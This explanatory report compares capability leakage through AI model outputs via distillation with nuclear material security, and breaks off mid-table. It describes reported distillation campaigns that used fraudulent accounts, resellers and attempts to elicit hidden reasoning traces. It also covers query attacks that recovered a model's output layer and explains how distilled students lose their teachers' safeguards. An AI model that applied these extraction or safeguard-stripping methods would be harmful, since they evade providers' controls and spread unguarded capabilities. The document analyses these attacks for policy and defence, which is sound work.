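# Capability leakage through AI model outputs: what distillation leaves of weight security, and why fissile material has no close counterpart

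## How a model's capabilities can be copied without its files

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers at great expense, and a computer combines them with a user's text to work out a reply. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, so the companies with the strongest models keep the file secret. Some of the thinking about how to do this comes from the nuclear field, where security means keeping custody of uranium and plutonium.

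A company that keeps its model's weights secure still sells use of the model. Customers send text and receive responses through a serving interface, which can be a programming interface (API) for software, an app, or a cloud company that resells access. This query access doesn't give customers the weights, but a rival can collect the responses and train another model on them. In this process, called distillation, the model that produces the responses is the teacher and the model trained on them is the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation to three Chinese AI companies.

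If a rival can learn from a model's answers, the benefit of guarding the model's weights file depends on what the interface outputs and how much a student model can learn from it.

### From prompts to a trained student

The procedure is simple. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran all of it at small scale to test defences against it. Jiang chose 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. The teacher, an open model with 14 billion weights, answered each prompt once. Jiang then trained a 7-billion-weight student on these prompts and answers, and tested it on problems outside the training set.

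The choice of prompts determines which abilities transfer. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, distinguish task-specific distillation, which uses all the available queries on one valuable skill such as coding, from attempts to imitate all of a teacher model's abilities, which usually take far more data. A rival with limited access will tend to choose task-specific distillation.

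A distiller can filter the teacher's answers before training on them. Jiang deliberately left this step out to model a naive attacker. A more careful distiller asks the same question several times and combines the replies, or discards answers that fail a check, such as comparing a maths result with the known solution or running a program. The student can then train on answers that are better than the teacher's average.

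The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of an existing model to make it more likely to reproduce the example answers. Jiang's student could already follow instructions and solve problems before it saw any of the teacher's text, and somebody had paid for the data and chips that gave it those abilities. The added text also doesn't always help. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, reports many cases in which the outputs of a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse.

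### Training on probabilities and training on text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the user normally sees only that token.

Distillation in its original form used the whole list of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large image and speech models into cheaper ones, and as Google researchers they could read everything the teacher computed. Their student minimizes

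$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for option $i$, and $p_i$ is the resulting probability. The sum over $j$ covers all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. The student's probability, $q_i$, is calculated the same way from its own logits. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, making very small ones large enough to affect training. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

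The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry a lot of information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier may give only a tiny probability that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. A student trained on these probabilities can learn which classes the teacher treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues also used a larger network's probabilities to train a small network to recognize handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training images. Once they had corrected its bias against answering "3", the small network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about their shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to images of other digits.

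A rival who sees only text has to use another objective. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed it for machine translation. In its simplest form the student minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the $N$ tokens of the teacher's reply, and $q(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$ is the probability that the student gives to the $n$-th of those tokens after reading the prompt and the reply up to that point. The teacher's probabilities appear nowhere in the formula. As Kim and Rush point out, this is the ordinary objective for training on text, applied to text that a model happens to have written.

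A three-word vocabulary is enough to show the difference. Suppose the prompt is "This morning the sky is", the temperature is 1, and the two models give the probabilities in the table. The last two columns show how much one training example pushes each of the student's logits up or down, which equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push when the student sees all probabilities | Push when it sees only "grey" |
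|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| cloudy | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| loud | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

If the student sees all the teacher's probabilities, the loss is −(0.60 log 0.40 + 0.35 log 0.20 + 0.05 log 0.40), or about 1.16, and it can fall to 0.82, where the student agrees with the teacher exactly. Training raises the student's probability for "cloudy", which the teacher rates as a good continuation, and lowers it for "loud". If the student sees only that the teacher wrote "grey", the target is 1 for "grey" and 0 for the rest. The loss is then −log 0.40, about 0.92, and it reaches zero only if the student gives no probability to the other two words. Training now lowers "cloudy" along with "loud", because the student can't learn from the one word it sees that "cloudy" was sensible and "loud" absurd.

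Repeating the query partly solves this. Over a hundred replies, the teacher would write "grey" about 60 times, "cloudy" about 35 times and "loud" about 5 times, and the average push would be close to the column for full probabilities. But the estimate for "cloudy" would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take roughly 2,300 replies for one position in one text. Three possible words at each of ten positions already give 59,049 possible texts, so it makes more sense to use the queries on many different prompts and let the student generalize across them.

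A student model can learn a lot from the teacher's text alone. In Kim and Rush's German-to-English test, the translation chosen by a simple search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, so a student trained on such text sees only a small part of what the teacher computed. Yet on English-to-German translation, students trained on the teacher's text did better than students trained to match its word-by-word probabilities. Translation is a narrow task, and the researchers owned both models, so the result doesn't settle how much a general-purpose model leaks, but it is evidence against the idea that hiding the probabilities prevents copying.

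Interconnects argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation, because interfaces no longer expose what the 2015 method needs. That fairly describes current practice, though some interfaces used to expose much more.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

Plain answers are the easiest model output to collect, and the text objective requires nothing else. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, notes that the distiller doesn't need a collection of human translations, because the teacher model produces the translations. For other tasks too, the distiller can start with only a set of questions and have the teacher answer them.

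A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer, gives the student far more to train on than the answer alone. If the answer to a maths problem is "42", the student has only a token or two to learn from, whereas a written derivation supplies hundreds, each showing it what to do next. Jiang's student scored 67.8% on competition problems after training on full solutions and 31.4% after training on bare answers. Providers therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary, and outsiders try to get around this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes attempts to have the model write out its reasoning, and others that submit a line of reasoning for the model to criticize and improve. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes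 an operation of this sort whose operators worked through conversations with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

Grades serve a different kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts at a task and receives a reward for the good ones. Text from a teacher can't replace those attempts, and according to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the compute, which the student's owner has to supply. But the teacher can score the attempts, which gives the student feedback on its own mistakes that a stock of model answers can't provide. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, one of the three companies it named, used Claude in this way, with grading against written criteria. Interconnects doubts that those grades fed a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. A teacher can also write the tasks. According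 to Anthropic, some of the traffic was aimed at producing the tens of thousands of distinct problems that reinforcement learning requires.

### Fragments of the weights

Queries can also reveal a few of the weights themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in query fees. This layer is a table of numbers that converts the model's internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand values, into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Because there are far fewer values than scores, the scores can't all vary independently. An attacker who collects enough scores can use ordinary linear algebra to find the length of the internal list and then the table itself, up to a change of coordinates that no outsider can determine.

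OpenAI had given permission for the test and confirmed the results. The researchers also found the length of the internal list for two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger model, but withheld the figure at OpenAI's request. They did not try to extract the full layer, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently exploited the same weakness and estimated the length at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

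The leak came from two features of the interface, which returned probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI's now returns probabilities that are unaffected by the user's adjustments. The changes made the attack harder, but research on it continued. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the output layer of a small model, again up to a change of coordinates, using only the tokens the model output.

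Recovering this one layer is far from having the whole file. In LLaMA-7B, an open model whose dimensions are public, the corresponding layer has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share falls to 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason. Different inner layers can produce identical outputs, so an observer can't determine from the outputs which of them the model contains. In Khilar's toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one inner table had no effect on the output. Nobody has proved the equivalent for a full-sized model.

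Any protection this gives the exact weights does not extend to the model's abilities. A great many different sets of weights can produce similar replies, so a student model doesn't need the teacher's. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation already does, but on the evidence so far, such attacks are much less of a threat.

### Permission

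Distillation is a standard and lawful technique inside a company. Developers use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one, and they can work with the large model's full probabilities and inner states. Anthropic's post calls the method "widely used and legitimate", and Interconnects credits internal distillation for a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) mentions that OpenAI offers distillation as a service in its API. The Frontier Model Forum also considers distillation of an open model authorized if the model's licence allows it.

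The dispute concerns distillation without permission. Providers' terms of service have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, though Interconnects reports no known action against the smaller developers who did so. Distillers who break those terms, usually through disguised accounts, use the same training formulas as everyone else, and according to the Forum's brief, each method it lists also has benign uses. It is also unclear what kind of wrong this is. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether copying from a model is theft or simply learning if nobody holds copyright in its output.

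## Whether nuclear material gives anything away when it is used

People can reasonably disagree about whether copying from a model is theft, but anyone who takes plutonium leaves its owner with less. Plutonium is also very hard to make. As an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture recounts, the wartime American bomb project needed enormous reactors to produce kilograms of it instead of micrograms, and the government kept sites such as Oak Ridge and Hanford off the map. A state or group that can't build such reactors has to buy or steal the material, so it makes sense to guard existing stocks.

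The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, publishes recommendations for guarding them as INFCIRC/225. The fifth revision dates from 2011, and NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) still describes it as the recognized international benchmark. Governments can make these recommendations binding. A US export regulation, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), requires countries that receive American nuclear material to give it protection at least comparable to that recommended in INFCIRC/225.

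Model weights sometimes get similar treatment. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection, so someone had to carry the weights in. That month, anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could query o3.

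### The material balance

Guards may not notice an insider who takes a little at a time, so nuclear operators also keep accounts. They divide a site into areas, measure everything that enters or leaves each one, and from time to time measure what is there. The Safeguards Glossary of the IAEA gives the equation that they use:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

$PB$ is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, $X$ is everything added, $Y$ is everything removed, and $PE$ is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that amount and what the operator finds.

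Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. Its books then show 500 kg. If the operator measures 497 kg at the end of the year, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is (400 + 1,000 − 900) − 497, or 3 kg.

Those 3 kg may not be missing, because scales and chemical analyses have errors. For uranium fuel fabrication, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.3%, which is 3 kg on the 1,000 kg that came in. A gap of 12 kg would be four times the expected error and much harder to explain. If an area holds only whole items, such as finished fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. The sender and the receiver each measure shipments. If the sender records 100 kg and the receiver finds 95 kg, someone has to account for the other 5 kg.

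This accounting is imprecise. In reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1%, or 10 kg a year for a plant that handles 1,000 kg. That is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Inspectors therefore supplement the yearly balance with seals and surveillance, and some large plants keep accounts in close to real time.

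Running a reactor changes its inventory of nuclear material, because fission destroys uranium while other reactions create plutonium. The operator calculates both amounts from the reactor's records and enters them as "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production", and inspectors can check these changes. Theft is recorded under "other loss".

### The same sum for a model

Now suppose an AI company has 40 copies of a weights file on its servers. Over a year it adds none and deletes none, and at the end it counts 40. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is (40 + 0 − 0) − 40, which is zero. The result would be the same whether the model sat idle all year or answered millions of queries from distillers, because each answer gives the customer text to train on without removing anything from the file.

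The equation would also miss a stolen file, because the thief makes a forty-first copy and leaves the other 40 in place. Companies therefore have to look for signs of the theft itself, such as an unusual transfer of data.

An AI company counts the answers it sells because it charges for them. But it has no remaining stock to check against those sales, and the total doesn't show what customers did with the text. A distiller and an ordinary software firm can each buy a million answers and receive the same bill.

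Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology often note that model weights can be copied, but pay less attention to what a model's outputs give away. *Weights Proliferation* (2026), a short note on regulating computing power, argues that the analogy fails on accounting, because enriched uranium is a physical quantity whereas weights are information that costs nothing to copy. But it deals with weights that someone has released or leaked. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, proposes controls on AI chips modelled on those for uranium, and concedes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The differences that Hatz collects from the literature include AI's intangible software, its speed of development, the leading role of private companies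 and the difficulty of verification, but not leakage through outputs.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* comes closer because it connects the leak with ordinary business. It points out that companies make money by giving many people access to their models, which makes the spread of those models harder to prevent. Popular commentary has made the specific point about distillation, but that point rarely appears in academic comparisons of AI and nuclear material.

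### Debris from weapons tests

Nuclear technology does reveal some information when it is used. A bomb exploded in the open air scatters its remains over a large part of the world, where other states can collect them. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how the US Air Force assigned this work to a squadron of B-29 bombers modified for weather observation. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, doubted that a high-altitude explosion would leave enough particles, or large enough ones, to detect, but the Air Force detected the first Soviet test in 1949.

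Debris may also carry information about a bomb's design. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952. The design relied on Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam's idea that the fusion reactions should take place under strong compression. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that Mike's fallout may well have revealed this idea to the Soviet Union, which tested a comparable bomb in 1955. They were more definite that Britain had learned the key to the design from that Soviet test's debris, which the United States had supplied.

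The Soviet half of this story is doubtful. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, notes that Hirsch and Mathews relied heavily on interviews with the physicist Hans Bethe, and Soviet weapon scientists later denied the Soviet part of the account. But the British case is enough to show that a rival can learn from a weapon by studying the debris left by its use. Doing so takes skill, and De Geer judges that France probably didn't collect and analyse foreign debris carefully enough.

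Those who successfully analyzed debris learned a principle, but they still had to design a weapon around it and provide the uranium and plutonium. The principle is no longer much of a secret. *From classified to commonplace*, Wellerstein's history of the hydrogen bomb "secret", traces its path from an icon of nuclear secrecy to children's textbooks. Yet only a handful of states have built hydrogen bombs, partly because of treaties and politics and partly because the material is hard to get.

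An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares nuclear weapons and AI in general terms: a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require finite physical inputs. A distiller needs a model to start from and chips, which could be compared to uranium. But the chips can be reused for the next training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A distiller also collects more than a principle, because the answers are the examples on which the student trains.

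### Reactor fuel before and after use

Companies that enrich uranium sell the product of a difficult process. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need a few per cent. Enriching uranium to that level takes well over half of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, so a customer who buys reactor fuel gets much of that work already done. Buying a model's answers is fairly similar, because a reasoning trace also gives the customer some of the supplier's expensive work, which the customer might have been unable to do.

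The buyer would still need an enrichment plant to enrich the uranium further. The IAEA classes low-enriched uranium (below 20%) as "indirect use" material because it requires more processing before it can be used in a weapon. The agency estimates that converting such uranium into finished metal components would take 3 to 12 months, compared with 7 to 10 days for highly enriched metal. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that their owner has tested the processes.

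The sale also reduces the supplier's stock. A kilogram of fuel goes to one customer, whose reactor uses it up, and the customer has to come back for more. A distiller can save a set of answers and train any number of student models on it. Those models can then generate answers to train further students, whereas reactor fuel can't enrich the next batch of uranium.

Used fuel is a harder case, because it contains plutonium that wasn't there when the supplier delivered it. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, and some of its atoms capture a neutron and turn into plutonium after two radioactive decays. The reactor's operator and host state are left with this plutonium, but they can use it only after a reprocessing plant separates it from the highly radioactive fission products in the fuel.

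A supplier can deal with this by taking the fuel back. Russia fuels Iran's Bushehr power reactor, and the two countries agreed in 2005 that the spent fuel would return to Russia. This is possible because fuel assemblies are separate objects that both sides can count, and when an assembly leaves the country, its plutonium goes with it.

Breeder reactors make more plutonium than they consume, but they do so by converting uranium, not by copying plutonium. Each new plutonium atom comes from a uranium atom that somebody loaded into the reactor, and the operator has to record the gain as nuclear production. The new plutonium stays with the operator. People who buy the reactor's electricity are in the position of a model's customers, and they receive no plutonium however much electricity they use.

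### Know-how and drawings

Knowledge of how to enrich uranium can spread without any transfer of uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A centrifuge drawing is in this respect much more like a weights file than like uranium, because Urenco still had its designs and no material balance at its plants would have shown a loss.

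Khan got access to the centrifuge designs by working in the industry, and Pakistan still needed special metals, precision parts, uranium and years of engineering to use them. Urenco's customers received enriched uranium and couldn't work out the centrifuge's design from it. A language model's customers are better placed to copy it, because they can train their own models on its outputs.

States have long protected nuclear knowledge in its own right. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be "restricted data" no matter who produces it. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might break this law, even if it assembled them from public sources. But secrecy has a mixed record. Ord's history of the early bomb programme, as summarized by Hatz, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's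 security. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate if they were protected as strictly as those at Los Alamos.

IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) gives separate guidance on keeping information, including knowledge in people's heads, confidential, accurate and available to those who need it. According to the IAEA, people who want sensitive information often send many requests to different parts of the same organization. If each part answers without consulting the others, the organization may disclose something it would otherwise have withheld. The IAEA advises passing all requests through one central office if possible. Distillers who spread their queries over many accounts are doing something similar, though each answer they collect may be harmless. A draft of the next edition, IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), adds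 that someone who obtains enough information can sometimes infer the context that makes it useful.

These rules for information are a much better guide to model outputs than the rules for material. But they start from "need to know", under which people get access only to what their work requires. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public can't easily follow that principle, since its customers pay to ask about whatever they like.

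The guidance also offers little help once information has been disclosed. The IAEA warns that moving information to a more restricted class may be "impossible or ineffective" after wide disclosure. The same difficulty applies to a model's answers. Russia can take back a fuel assembly because there is only one of it, but if an AI company demands its answers back, the distiller can return or delete one copy and keep another. A student model that has already trained on the answers will also keep what it learned.

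## The view that query access is the larger leak

Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies believe that Chinese companies are already training models on answers collected from American ones. Google has seen similar attempts by companies and researchers around the world, and it comes closest to comparing them with theft of the model itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company saw no direct attack on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by the advanced hacking groups it tracks. But it often stopped attempts to copy its models' abilities through queries, and it thinks such copying can make breaking in unnecessary. The comparison covers only what Google noticed, and Google might not notice a skilled thief.

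The case that query access is the larger leak rests on four claims:

1. Collecting answers is cheap and easy to deny, and it can go on for as long as the model is on sale.
2. Distillers go after the abilities that cost the most to develop.
3. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.
4. Distillation weakens the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips.

If all four are true, a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead.

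### Cheap, continuous and deniable

Distillers pay for answers but not for the research behind them. In their essay *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. The NSA, CISA and FBI report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) that Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

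Access is hard to cut off. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers there go through proxy resellers, which relay queries through their own accounts. In February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Distillers can also move to a new version of a model as soon as it comes out, whereas a stolen weights file is a copy of one version. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

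The reseller hides who is asking, and single queries often look innocent. Anthropic's example is a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, MiniMax also set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

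### The most expensive abilities

Anthropic found that the campaigns it reported in February concentrated on coding, agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps) and the use of software tools. Google describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models show their full reasoning, apparently to copy it in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning.

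These abilities are valuable partly because they are general. Anthropic argues that a student model that learns a teacher's reasoning can improve on subjects the queries never covered. Wildeford and Bearman add that a better coding model helps its owner build the next model, so the benefit of distillation could compound.

### Lost safeguards

A company that runs its own model can limit what people do with it by training it to refuse some requests and using separate programs, called classifiers, to block others. The classifiers stay on the company's servers, so a distiller never gets them. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if they appear in its training examples, and the distiller can leave them out. Anthropic therefore expects distilled models to lack the original's protections. If the student's owner then publishes its weights, nobody can supervise how people use it.

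Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject. The finding is important if it holds up, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

A test by the US standards agency NIST is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. But DeepSeek may have put less work into safety training, in which case its model would have complied just as often without any distillation. A proper test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of which had been trained on the teacher's answers.

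Safeguards can also reduce what a distiller gets. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.AI, tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic says its safeguards foiled the attempt, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model because they considered those less well protected. One company's safeguards are therefore of limited use if a competitor sells a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

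Wildeford and Bearman also worry about the effect on American developers. Some decide whether to release a model by asking how much risk it would add to what is already available. If a distilled model with few safeguards is available, a riskier American release will seem to add less.

### Chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to slow the training of powerful models in China. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that these controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. The teacher model runs on chips in the American company's data centres or those of its cloud partners, so a distiller benefits from hardware it may not be allowed to buy.

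Anthropic, which supports chip controls, says distillation undermines them and also makes them look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for independent Chinese progress. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. But Anthropic also says large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. If so, chip controls still slow distillers down, and distillation only partly undermines the controls.

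### The campaigns on record

In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The memo also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party services to get round OpenAI's restrictions (quoted by Just Security). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

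Most of the published counts come from Anthropic. It reported on three companies in February and seven in September. Between those reports, it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which owns the Qwen models. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives the letter's figures. SCSP, a US think tank, lists the targets in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

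| Disclosed in 2026 | Company named | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | None | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Not given | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| February (Anthropic) | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | See total | Not given | Reasoning, grading |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | See total | Not given | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use |
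| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | See total | Not given | Agentic coding, tool use |
| **February total for Anthropic** | All three | **Over 16 million** | **About 24,000** | Not given | |
| June (Euronext, SCSP) | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| September (Anthropic) | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, agentic tasks |
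| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July | Reasoning, answers to customers' requests |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July | Reasoning, answers to customers' requests |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, grading, hacking problems |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions, grading |

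The September report also names MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no counts for either. The agencies' list of six companies leaves out SenseTime and Xiaomi and adds StepFun. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The June figure covers 45 days, and 36 of them also fall within the three months covered by the September figure. Anthropic doesn't explain how the two figures relate. If it counted the same way both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July is 151 million plus the count for the last nine days of April, which puts it between 151 million and about 180 million.

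The campaign also appears to have grown. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate was steady, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June, which leaves 128 million for the next 56 days, or 2.3 million a day. That is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. But Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June, in which case the growth was smaller.

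### Relayed requests and purchased conversations

Some of this traffic came from the distillers' customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 of them, showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges. It then built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from the saved exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who were using coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their saved conversations through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of a new model partly to attract conversations for this purpose.

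Relaying customers' requests gives a distiller a steady supply of realistic tasks. It also makes the traffic harder to recognize, because real people wrote them. But it also exposes those customers' data to the American company. Anthropic found surveillance footage that a user with probable links to the Chinese military had uploaded to track one person, as well as working login details for a Russian government database.

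A distiller can also buy other people's conversations with a model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which kept the transcripts and sold them. Such a buyer needs no account with Anthropic, so banning accounts will stop it only if Anthropic can also shut out the services that collect the transcripts.

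### What the counts measure

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to act against them, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. It bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In February it said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that other AI companies had seen some of the same actors. Outsiders can't check this without the logs. SCSP describes the counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. The press and government accounts that repeat Anthropic's numbers add no evidence for them.

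OpenAI's accusations add some evidence because they concern a different company's systems. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) concluded that there is "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Toner directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. It seems very likely that large campaigns took place, even if some of the counts are wrong.

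The number of exchanges measures the campaigns' effort rather than how much they achieved. One exchange can be a long programming session or a request to grade one answer. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and most of them used Claude to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. Another company sent over 12,000 requests just to find out which techniques would reveal Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. But the counts leave out purchased conversations, which Anthropic would originally have seen as somebody else's use.

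The agencies nevertheless argue that the size and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. This doesn't follow, because a company might collect millions of answers for a modest benefit if they are cheap enough. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up, and notes that it can speed up or replace only some stages of training. According to Defense One (2026), the White House similarly conceded in its April memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

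Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, also accept that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". There is good evidence that rivals are collecting outputs, but the uncertainty about how much capability they gain leaves a large gap in the argument.

### Teachers newer than their students

The agencies' advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those twelve models were available.

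| Teachers on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version they could realistically have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
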